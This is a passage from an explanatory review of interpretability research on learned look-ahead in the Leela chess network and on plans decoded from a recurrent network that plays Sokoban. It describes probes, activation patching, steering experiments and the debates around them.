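To test whether these piece movement heads trace the consequences of a future move, the researchers cut the routes out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In the knight puzzle, they would cut every route out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4, where the rook currently stands. Leela could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but these heads could not pass on its effect on the king. The measurements used longer lines, with further moves to consider after the third, so the knight puzzle only illustrates the method.

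In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same square's routes in heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did cutting routes out of a random square. The damage from cutting the routes of the third move's target therefore depended on which piece would arrive there, not only on the square's location. If only location mattered, cutting the routes in bishop heads should often have done as much damage as cutting them in rook heads.

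### A probe for the third move

To check that the information on the third move's target identifies the move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, using the same kind of comparison that L12H12 makes between squares. Given the first move's target t₁, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on each square y:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y)·(V h_t₁) + c]

The matrices U and V each reduce a square's 768 numbers to 32, and c is a learned bias. The probe is called bilinear because it multiplies numbers from one square by numbers from another. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, starts from the third move's target and predicts the source:

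Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [(U′ h_y)·(V′ h_t₃) + c′]

In the knight puzzle, the first probe receives g6, which the researchers can get from Leela's output. It compares the numbers at g6 with those at every square and should give h4 the highest probability. The second probe compares h4 with every square and should pick d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. The probe applied after layer 12 correctly predicted the third move's target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe could not have calculated most of the answers by itself from the pieces' locations.

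This control does not rule out every simpler explanation. Leela's layers might mark squares where a rook could give a dangerous check, and a probe might infer the third move from those marks. Razlighi and colleagues used a stricter baseline for their image model, a probe given the board and the correct first move. The image model's hidden states still predicted the later moves better than this baseline, and both moves were easiest to predict from the middle of the network. Jenner and colleagues report no such baseline for Leela, so it is unclear how far the 92% exceeds what a probe could infer from the position and the first move.

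In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked Jenner how much the probe could prove. Jenner replied that its results would have been suggestive but hard to interpret without the interventions. He also described trying to change Leela's play using the direction the probe had found. Removing that direction often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes to the hidden state. The team had no results in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move. The probe and the interventions support each other because they identify the same square, but nobody has shown that Leela uses exactly the numbers the probe reads.

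### Longer lines and patterns of squares

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz applied these tests to the same network on longer sequences of moves. He grouped puzzles by where the moves land, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice belongs to group 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In group 123, all three moves land on different squares.

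To test longer lines, Cruz used five-move puzzles from the original set and about 2,200 new seven-move puzzles. Patching the fifth move's target affected Leela's first move in most groups, but the effect was strong in group 11223 and barely visible in group 11233. Patching the seventh move's target had a small effect. The probes became less accurate with each further move, and the probe for the seventh move was only slightly better than the same probe on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

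Much of the variation depended on where three successive moves landed. If A, B and C stand for different squares, the patching effects on the third and fifth moves had this order:

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures on the square the solver has just reached, and the solver then moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
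| ACC | The solver captures on the square the opponent has just reached | Weakest |

For the seventh move, AAC and ABC had similar effects. Jenner and colleagues had already noticed weaker results when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, cutting L12H12's route from the third move's target to the first move's target had less effect than cutting all its other routes together.

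L12H12 responded to the same patterns later in a line. In groups such as 11223 and 11234, it also carried information from the fifth move's target to the first move's target. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela learned a general mechanism for certain sequences of captures and moves and can apply it at different points in a line. Some groups, including 12334, did not fit. L12H12 mattered most in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more important in the others.

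The probes could also predict the opponent's second and fourth moves, although patching their separate target squares had no strong direct effect. Leela's hidden states therefore contain information about the replies, but these tests do not show whether or how Leela uses it.

### Whether Leela compares lines

Jenner and colleagues did not test for search, because each of their puzzles has one clearly best line. Cruz instead looked for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Each move had to lead to its own clear continuation, and the solver's moves had to end on four different squares. Roughly 600 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and his other conditions.

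When Cruz patched the target square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to play the first move of the other line. One would expect this if each first move's score depended on a later move in its own line. The attention head L12H12 also carried information back along each line, with little sign of mixing the two.

The rise in A's probability is limited evidence that Leela compares the two lines, because its move probabilities add up to 1, so anything that makes B's first move less likely makes the other moves more likely. The result suggests that Leela can represent later moves from two lines at once, but it may compare them only when the output layer turns scores into probabilities. That would still be a simple form of search. The groups contained only 36 to 111 puzzles and the effects varied between them, so the evidence is much weaker than for look-ahead along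 one line.

Jenner described a related, unpublished test to Filan. In a few positions, White had two possible first moves that each started a mating sequence. Intervening on only one of them left Leela's evaluation high, while intervening on both lowered it, which is consistent with Leela representing both moves as winning. The team did not find a way to run the test on many puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how Leela evaluates competing first moves. The researchers approximated every attention and feed-forward layer of BT4, a newer Leela network, with features that are mostly inactive in any one position. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one marks the squares a bishop can reach, and 98.7% of its sampled activations fitted that description. The researchers then suppressed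 features one at a time to see which ones changed the probability of a move or the activity of later features.

Lin and colleagues applied this to a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking on h7 with the queen. The network gave the mating move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check and 26.1% for another queen capture. In assessing the mate, it used information about White's bishop on d3 and the squares defended by Black's rook on f7. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figure to excessive weight on a defensive consideration involving the pawn on g2.

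Across positions, they found that the features supporting different candidate moves formed largely parallel pathways, and that information about each move gathered on its source and target squares in later layers. The location of this information supports Jenner and colleagues' guess about where to look, and the parallel pathways fit Cruz's finding that Leela processes alternatives separately. But a network can assess several first moves in parallel without following any of them to the opponent's reply. In the detailed example, the queen makes a capture that ends the game, so the example gives no evidence about longer lines.

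### Selected puzzles and missing steps

Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, so their results do not show how often Leela uses it. They claim only that it does so in some positions. In a post published with the paper, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, where much of Leela's strength comes from making many good ordinary decisions. He told Filan that even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. He guesses that Leela always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler rules are often enough to determine its move.

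Choosing puzzles that Leela solved is less of a problem. The researchers needed to know which line to look for, and a network that gets a puzzle wrong might be following any of many wrong ones. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though an earlier layer favours the right move, and found similar but somewhat weaker effects.

Nobody has a complete account of how the look-ahead works. L12H12 carries information from h4 to g6, but the experiments do not explain how Leela identifies h4 as important. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the piece movement heads probably have many uses unrelated to future moves. The features found by Lin and colleagues explain some of the steps in particular positions, but they do not describe a general procedure.

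### Look-ahead or a pattern several moves long

A chess-playing commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. He suggested that Leela recognises patterns spanning several moves. It could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when the king is on h8, White covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

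Such a network would also need information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can use that square. Patching h4 would therefore damage its play, as it does Leela's. The commenter argued that the two kinds of network differ in how they obtain this information. A network that looks ahead could combine a familiar check with a familiar way of blocking it even if the two never appeared together in its training data, while one that relied on stored patterns would need examples of the combination.

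Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between knowing a pattern and running an algorithm. A network might know the pattern only for these exact squares, or for a rook anywhere on the h-file, or for any piece that gives mate along an open line. The more general the pattern, the harder it is to distinguish from an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and considered the attention heads the best evidence of generality, because the same heads work across many positions. Cruz's later finding that the attention head L12H12 is used for both third and fifth moves supports his view.

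In September 2024 the commenter tested his view in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. He reasoned that if Leela finds the first move by calculating ahead to the mate, its value estimate should also show a high chance of winning. To get unfamiliar positions, he collected 193,704 composed chess problems. He checked them with Stockfish and kept 1,895 that had exactly one winning move, most of them forced mates.

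Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. The other results looked unlike calculation:

- Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates take more calculation.
- Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% on those it missed.
- When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even on problems where Leela chose the winning move.

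The post concludes that calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but allows that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. It adds that short composed mates often have more surprising first moves, which could explain why Leela did worse on them.

Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have chosen the right first move because it looked natural, without computing the winning line, in which case its value estimate would not be expected to rise. His team had tried to avoid this by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. He agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not think the results ruled out a larger contribution.

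An experiment in the original paper gives Jenner's answer some support. The researchers repeated their interventions but measured Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of its move probabilities, and the results were similar. Patching the third move's target lowered the estimate. On these puzzles, the information about the later move therefore affects both outputs, a connection the post did not find on composed problems. Both findings could be right, because the two sets of puzzles are very different.

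Look-ahead, as defined here, does not require step-by-step calculation, and the evidence that Leela looks ahead in the selected puzzles is strong. The dispute is mainly about how far the mechanism generalises. The commenter proposed testing this by training a network to choose moves and predict forced mates, with one tactical pattern left out of the mate-prediction examples. If the network still recognised mates of that kind, it would probably be using its knowledge of the moves to work out where they lead. Jenner expected a narrow pattern to transfer even without much calculation, so the test would need to leave out a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

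### What a board decoder would have had to find

Jenner and colleagues first considered probing Leela for complete future positions, as Wichers and colleagues later tried to do with a decoder. In the post, Jenner explains why this was difficult. A linear probe may fail if the researcher describes the future board differently from how Leela stores it, because the probe may be unable to convert one form into the other. It is also unclear which board to look for, since Leela might represent the most likely one, several at once, or a separate one for each first move.

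The experiments they ran instead differ from the chess decoding experiment in nearly every respect:

| | Board decoder on the AlphaZero-style network | Tests on Leela |
|---|---|---|
| What the decoder or probe predicts | The contents of all 64 squares | The source and target squares of one later move |
| Hidden states used for training | The first convolutional layer and the last shared layer | The same layer that the researchers test |
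| Correct answers for later moves | None | The solutions to puzzles with one clear line |
| Test of whether the network uses the information | None | Patching squares and cutting attention routes |

In the knight puzzle, a complete representation of the position after three moves would show the rook on h4, a black pawn on g6, d4 and h7 empty, the white knight gone, and every piece that had not moved. The probe for the third move has to find only h4 and d4. The researchers also train it on the layer they test, so it does not depend on the shared-format assumption. It could find the future move even if Leela marked h4 with numbers quite unlike those for a rook already there.

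None of these tests shows that Leela stores a complete future board. The results are consistent with a network that tracks only the few squares that matter to a line of play.

In these puzzles, Leela's hidden states encode the exact square where a piece will land two turns later, and the interventions show that information on this square affects the first move. These results count heavily against the claim that chess networks plan only in abstract terms, because a plan that specified only an attack on the kingside would not distinguish h4 from the squares around it.

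The weaker claim that only distant moves are coarse could still be true. Cruz's signals fade by the seventh move, which fits this claim, but they would also fade if Leela computed less about distant moves. Training a probe to predict only the region of the board where the seventh move lands could distinguish these explanations. If that probe clearly beat its controls while the probe for the exact square did not, Leela would be representing the move coarsely. The puzzles also give little information about quiet positions, where a coarse plan would be more useful.

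The decoding experiment used a different, convolutional network, so Leela's look-ahead does not prove that this network also looked ahead. Both networks learn to match the moves that a tree search favors, so look-ahead would help both, but attention lets Leela's transformer send information directly from h4 to g6. Some versions of Leela are convolutional, and researchers could patch individual squares and train the same kind of probe on them. If those tests found the rook's future move on h4 and a board decoder still failed on the same hidden states, the decoder's failure on the AlphaZero-style network would be very weak evidence that the network had no plan.

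## Leela's preferred move at each layer

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela does not always determine its move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at which move Leela's policy network favours at each layer. In some puzzles, a middle layer gives the winning move the highest probability, but the final output favours a different move. The revised version, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines whether look-ahead still operates in these puzzles and why Leela plays a different move.

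### Applying the policy head to earlier layers

The researchers adapted the logit lens to Leela's policy head. GPT-2 adds the result of each step of a layer to a running total, and Leela also normalises the total after each addition:

GPT-2: h ← h + F(LayerNorm(h))
Leela: h ← LayerNorm(αh + F(h))

F is one step of a layer (attention or feed-forward), and α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a square's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. A hidden state taken after layer 8 has not gone through the 12 normalisations in layers 9 to 14, so the policy head would receive numbers in a format it was not trained on.

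The researchers therefore run the hidden state through the remaining layers with every F set to zero:

h ← LayerNorm(αh)

The later layers then only rescale the numbers. The researchers also leave out the learned constants in these normalisations, which changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method involves no training, which is an advantage here because a tuned lens, trained to match the final output, would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that the researchers are looking for.

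The policy head then turns the result into probabilities for the legal moves in the current position. This method could not show the opponent's reply, or a complete future board even if a hidden state contained one.

### Playing strength and move rankings

The researchers measured how good each layer's moves are by holding a tournament in which every layer played as a separate program. Each program always chose the move it gave the highest probability, and each pair of programs played 200 openings from both sides.

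| Hidden state given to the policy head | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (Leela's normal output) | 2268 |

The six layers after layer 5 add only 124 rating points, while the last three add 1,151. This late rise begins at about the depth where Leela moves information about the third move to the first move's target square. Look-ahead may contribute to the rise, but the timing alone can't establish this. A layer with a low rating may also contain useful information that the policy head can't use until later layers process it.

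Leela does not settle gradually on its final ranking of the moves. The researchers compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of moves in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the final ranking is A, B, C and a middle layer ranks the moves B, A, C, two of the three pairs agree and τ is 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, τ was typically negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. Counting only moves that reached the top five at some layer gave nearly the same result, so changes in the order of bad moves do not explain it.

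The early layers' probabilities are about as concentrated on a few moves as the final ones, but the moves are different. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this with language models, whose predictions typically approach the final answer smoothly.

### Why the preferred moves are not a line of play

It would be a mistake to read Leela's preferred moves at successive layers as a plan. For example, in one puzzle that Leela solves, Black gives check with a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes the knight, and a black rook moves to h6 with checkmate.

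| Layer | Move with the highest probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Queen to f2 | 24% |
| 0 to 5 | Various captures by the queen or rook | 21–28% |
| 6 to 8 | Knight to g3 | 20–27% |
| 9 and 10 | Queen to g1 | 47–49% |
| 11 | Knight to g3 | 39% |
| 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% |
| 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% |
| 14 | Knight to g3 | 88% |

The table lists competing choices for Black's next move. Layers 11 and 12 show Black's two moves in the mating line, in the right order, but the 52% at layer 12 is the probability of moving the rook to h6 immediately, while the white pawn is still on h2, and that move loses. No layer shows White's capture. The queen move at layers 9 and 10 isn't part of the solution, since it gives up the queen for nothing.

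The rook move may still be an indirect sign of look-ahead. Leela scores present moves from the same squares on which it stores information about later ones, so information about the rook's later arrival on h6 might raise the score for moving it there immediately. This is conjecture, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggests a more ordinary reason for the move: the rook would attack along the h-file. To separate these explanations, a researcher could change each puzzle slightly so that the mating line fails but the immediate rook move stays about as attractive. If the rook move's probability at layer 12 then fell across many such puzzles, the conjecture would be more plausible.

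### A mate in two that Leela forgets

The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the output. They selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from about 900,000 on Lichess, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to find positions where look-ahead is likely. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. With similar filters, they collected 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

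In one forgotten puzzle, Black can take on f1 with check from the queen and mate on the next move. Every other move loses.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (mates in two) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
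| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 14 | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning move, a capture on f1, is the most likely move from layer 0 to layer 13, but in the output the most likely move is a queen retreat to c8. Yet when Leela evaluates the position after each move, it estimates Black's chance of winning at 99.8% after the capture and 0.3% after the retreat.

At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, so the high probability there may reflect a preference for captures and isn't evidence that Leela has already found the mate. The change at layer 12 is more informative, because the probability of the capture on f1 rises while that of the capture on h2 nearly disappears. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information back from the third move. When the researchers cut that head's route between the target squares of the third and first moves,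 the winning move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Some reversals are smaller. In another forgotten mate in two, the right move ends at 35.99% and a pawn move at 36.12%, so the puzzle counts as forgotten because of a difference of 0.13 percentage points.

### Look-ahead without the right move

An early preference for captures could explain many forgotten puzzles without any look-ahead. The right move is a capture in 77.9% of them and a check in 76.9%, and 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. The researchers therefore repeated the patching, attention and probing tests on these puzzles.

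Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones. The researchers also patched the third move's target square and compared the damage with that from patching a random square. They counted look-ahead as present if the damage exceeded the 95th percentile of the random patches. About 5% of puzzles would meet this standard by chance, but 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test met it.

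A stricter test is whether the right move depends on look-ahead to reach first place. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13, then cut the single route in L12H12. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other routes. Cutting the corresponding route in a second head, L13H3, as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information may reach the first move's target by other routes. Still, for many of the puzzles, nobody has shown that the right move led because of look-ahead.

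Much of the reversal happens in the last feed-forward step. The right move still ranks first in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles after the final attention step, but in none after the feed-forward step that follows. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the output favours a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check.

Training on the forgotten puzzles would have pushed the policy network towards the solution rather than rewarding this caution. The researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move. The positions probably never occurred in training, and the researchers think Leela is applying a preference that usually works. The last layer generally helps. It raises the median probability of the right move from 46.9% to 79.5% in solved puzzles, but lowers it from 26.2% to 15.9% in forgotten ones. When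 the full engine can search 800 positions, it plays the right move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles.

It would go too far to say that Leela has fully solved these puzzles internally. When it receives the puzzle position, its estimated chance of winning averages only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. The researchers explain this by comparing the estimate with the average over Leela's possible moves:

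V(s) ≈ Σₘ p(m) V(s after m)

Here V is the chance of winning for the player to move in the puzzle, and p(m) is the probability Leela gives to move m. The average on the right is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate, so Leela's two outputs agree. But Leela learned its value estimates from games played with search, which nearly always finds the winning move here. An accurate estimate of such games should therefore be much higher. The information about the later moves affects Leela's move probabilities without producing a correct evaluation of the position.

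### Steering against safe play

To find out what replaces the right move, the researchers measured how strongly each layer favours various features of a position. They used Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over its possible moves:

Δc = Σₘ p(m) [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

Suppose one of two legal moves improves the player's king safety by 20 points and the other reduces it by 40. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 75% and 25% has a preference of 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5, and a layer that gives them 90% and 10% has a preference of 14.

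In ordinary positions, Leela's early and middle layers favour moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. Later layers give more weight to protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift matches the quiet moves in forgotten puzzles, but the two trends could be unrelated.

The researchers tested the connection by changing the hidden states:

h̃ = h + α r **v**

In this formula, **v** is a unit vector that raises Leela's final preference for a concept, r is the average size of a hidden state at that layer, and α now sets the strength of the change. The researchers computed **v** from ordinary positions and added the same change to all 64 squares. A negative α lowers Leela's preference for the concept.

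The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. The researchers chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where Leela solved 519 that it had missed without the change and failed 129 that it had solved. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set. On the general set, directions for the safety-related concepts also worked better than random ones.

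This is good evidence that a preference for safe play helps to suppress the right move, but weaker evidence that steering restores a solution Leela had computed. The same change also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so making Leela play less safely could help even where it had not looked ahead.

The researchers partly addressed this by checking whether the concepts merely identify captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. Concepts that identified such moves better tended to work better for steering, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relation predicted. The researchers also steered Leela at layer 2 and followed 240 recovered puzzles through the later layers. The probability of the right move stayed close to its usual values until the last layer, where about three quarters of the gain appeared.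 Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final reversal, not by helping Leela find the move sooner. Cutting the look-ahead routes during steering would be a more direct test. If the recovered moves disappeared again, that would mean they depend on look-ahead.

The safety concepts only approximate whatever Leela represents, because people wrote Stockfish's formulas and the researchers decided which of them to count as safety. The measure also considers only the position one move later, so it may miss a preference that depends on a longer line. Forgotten puzzles also occur in Leela networks of other sizes, but the researchers ran their causal tests on only one network.

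Nobody has explained how the last layers carry out the reversal. The final feed-forward step plays a large role, but the study does not identify which of its computations make the right move less likely or how they respond to risk. The features that Lin and colleagues extracted from BT4 might help, because in their example a defensive consideration also seemed to lower the probability of an immediate mate. Until someone traces such a mechanism, a researcher who finds the correct continuation in Leela's hidden states cannot assume that Leela will play the first move of that continuation.

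## Plans decoded from networks that play Sokoban

Researchers understand a smaller network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, much more fully than they understand Leela's. They can decode its plan for a whole level and watch the plan form. They have also changed the plan so that the network takes a different route, and traced much of the computation to particular weights.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

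In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level is lost. The levels used in this research have a playable area of eight by eight squares, four boxes and four targets.

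Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. "Model-free" means the system has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves. It also has no search program.

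The network is called a DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is a stack of convolutional LSTM layers, and the hidden state of each layer has the same grid layout as the level. The version that most later work studies has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick:

s(t, 0) = s(t − 1, 3)
s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n − 1)) for n = 1, 2, 3

Here i(t) is the encoded picture of the level at step t, and s(t, n) is the hidden state after tick n. The weights in f are the same at every tick. Each move starts from the hidden state left by the previous one, so planning can continue across moves, whereas Leela's network starts afresh with every position.

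After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. The best feed-forward network tested by Guez and colleagues solved 96%, and a system with an explicit learned model of the game solved 84%. They then tested the DRC on harder levels and forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. The picture doesn't change during these steps, so the network gains only time to compute. Its success rate rose by about 5%, while an LSTM without a grid-shaped hidden state did not improve.

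Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour and treated the benefit from more ticks as a sign of it. But a network might also benefit from more ticks without planning, for example by spreading information further across the grid.

### A direction for every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own three-layer DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They then used linear probes to look for its plan. Because a push affects only neighbouring squares, they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, at the matching positions in its hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would move when it next stepped onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict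 that the event would never happen.

The researchers let the network finish the level and used a record of what it did as the correct answers for the probes. The probes therefore predict the network's own play, including its mistakes, whereas the probes on Leela predicted the solution to a puzzle.

Each probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds at one square, and has 160 weights. Accuracy would be misleading here because most squares never see another push. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

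F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the answer "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right, and R is the share of the true "up" squares that the probe labels "up". The table gives the average F1 over the five possible answers. A probe that always predicted "never" would score about 0.2.

| What the probe receives | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
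| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One square of the level itself | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 by 3 block of layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| A 3 by 3 block of the level itself | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The larger block helped the probes trained on the level much more than the probes trained on the hidden state. The network therefore stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

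Comparing against probes that read the level directly is a lenient test, because a probe that receives only one square, or nine, has no information about boxes and targets elsewhere. A copy of the DRC with random weights, the control used for Leela, would be a stricter comparison. Still, a linear probe with 32 inputs could hardly compute a route by itself.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of actions, one for each upcoming step. They trained probes to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead, giving them the whole hidden state of a layer and 64 times as many weights as the earlier probes. These did only slightly better than probes that received the level instead. The network seems to represent where pushes will happen but not when they will happen, at least in a linear form. A researcher who had only trained probes to predict future actions might have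 concluded that the DRC has no plan.

### How the plan changes with more computation

The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the level. To see how these routes develop, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels and decoded the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The average F1 rose over the ticks, meaning that later plans better matched what the agent eventually did.

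Another experiment links this improvement to the length of the route. In a set of handmade levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the level can no longer be solved. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen.

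The decoded plans suggest why. In examples with the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far box, one stretch at a time. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way instead.

In other examples, the plan changed after a conflict. Some plans first sent two boxes to the same target and later sent one of them elsewhere. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the plan switched to a way around it. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the plan changed in only some levels. They chose these examples from levels they had designed, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

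### Making the agent take a longer route

To test whether the network uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's own weights to the hidden state:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at one square, and w is the probe's weights for the chosen answer, such as "right" or "never". The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the network took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights to g at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

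| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights varied widely in their effects, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some diverted the agent often, presumably because any large disturbance along the short route can make that route less attractive. The trained probes succeeded much more often in every layer, so the content of the change mattered too.

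These interventions specified much of the new route. In a test on another 200 corridor levels, none of which the network solved without extra time, the researchers added only the information that the agent would later step into the corridor entrance. This doesn't specify what to do with the near box, but the network used it to choose an earlier move. Adding the information in layer 2 was highly successful at making the network push that box aside and solve the level.

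### Pacing and larger levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on another three-layer DRC, which has 1.29 million weights. They used levels that the network could not solve by taking the nearest reward. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 0.86 and predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The probe for the direction in which the agent leaves each square had an F1 of 0.72.

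Their interventions changed the hidden state only as much as necessary:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

Here p is the probe's weights for the desired direction. The formula raises the probe's score for that direction to α and leaves h unchanged if the score is already that high. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The agent then pushed the box as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

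Bush and colleagues had found the opposite, with more success in changing the agent's path than the box's route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later reported that the network uses the agent's planned path only while the agent is not pushing a box. This likely explains the earlier result, because in the levels Bush and colleagues designed to test changes to the agent's path, the agent has a long walk before it reaches the boxes.

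When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. The network keeps recomputing its plan during play, so a single change to the hidden state may not last.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle and returns to exactly the same situation, even though it loses points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and suggest that it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push. The decoded plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. They also trained a network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. It stood still for more of the steps in its cycles, but the total number of steps in cycles stayed the same. This fits their explanation, because standing still gives the network as much time to compute as walking in a circle.

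Pacing may also explain why forcing the agent to wait helps. Six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. Without the extra steps, in levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the agent tended to push that box onto its target about four steps too early.

The DRC can also plan on some levels larger than those it was trained on. Its convolutional layers can run on a grid of any size, but its final layers accept only one size. When the researchers replaced those final layers with probes, the network could solve some larger levels, including one of 13 by 17 squares.

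Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the network searches. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of a plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

### Path channels

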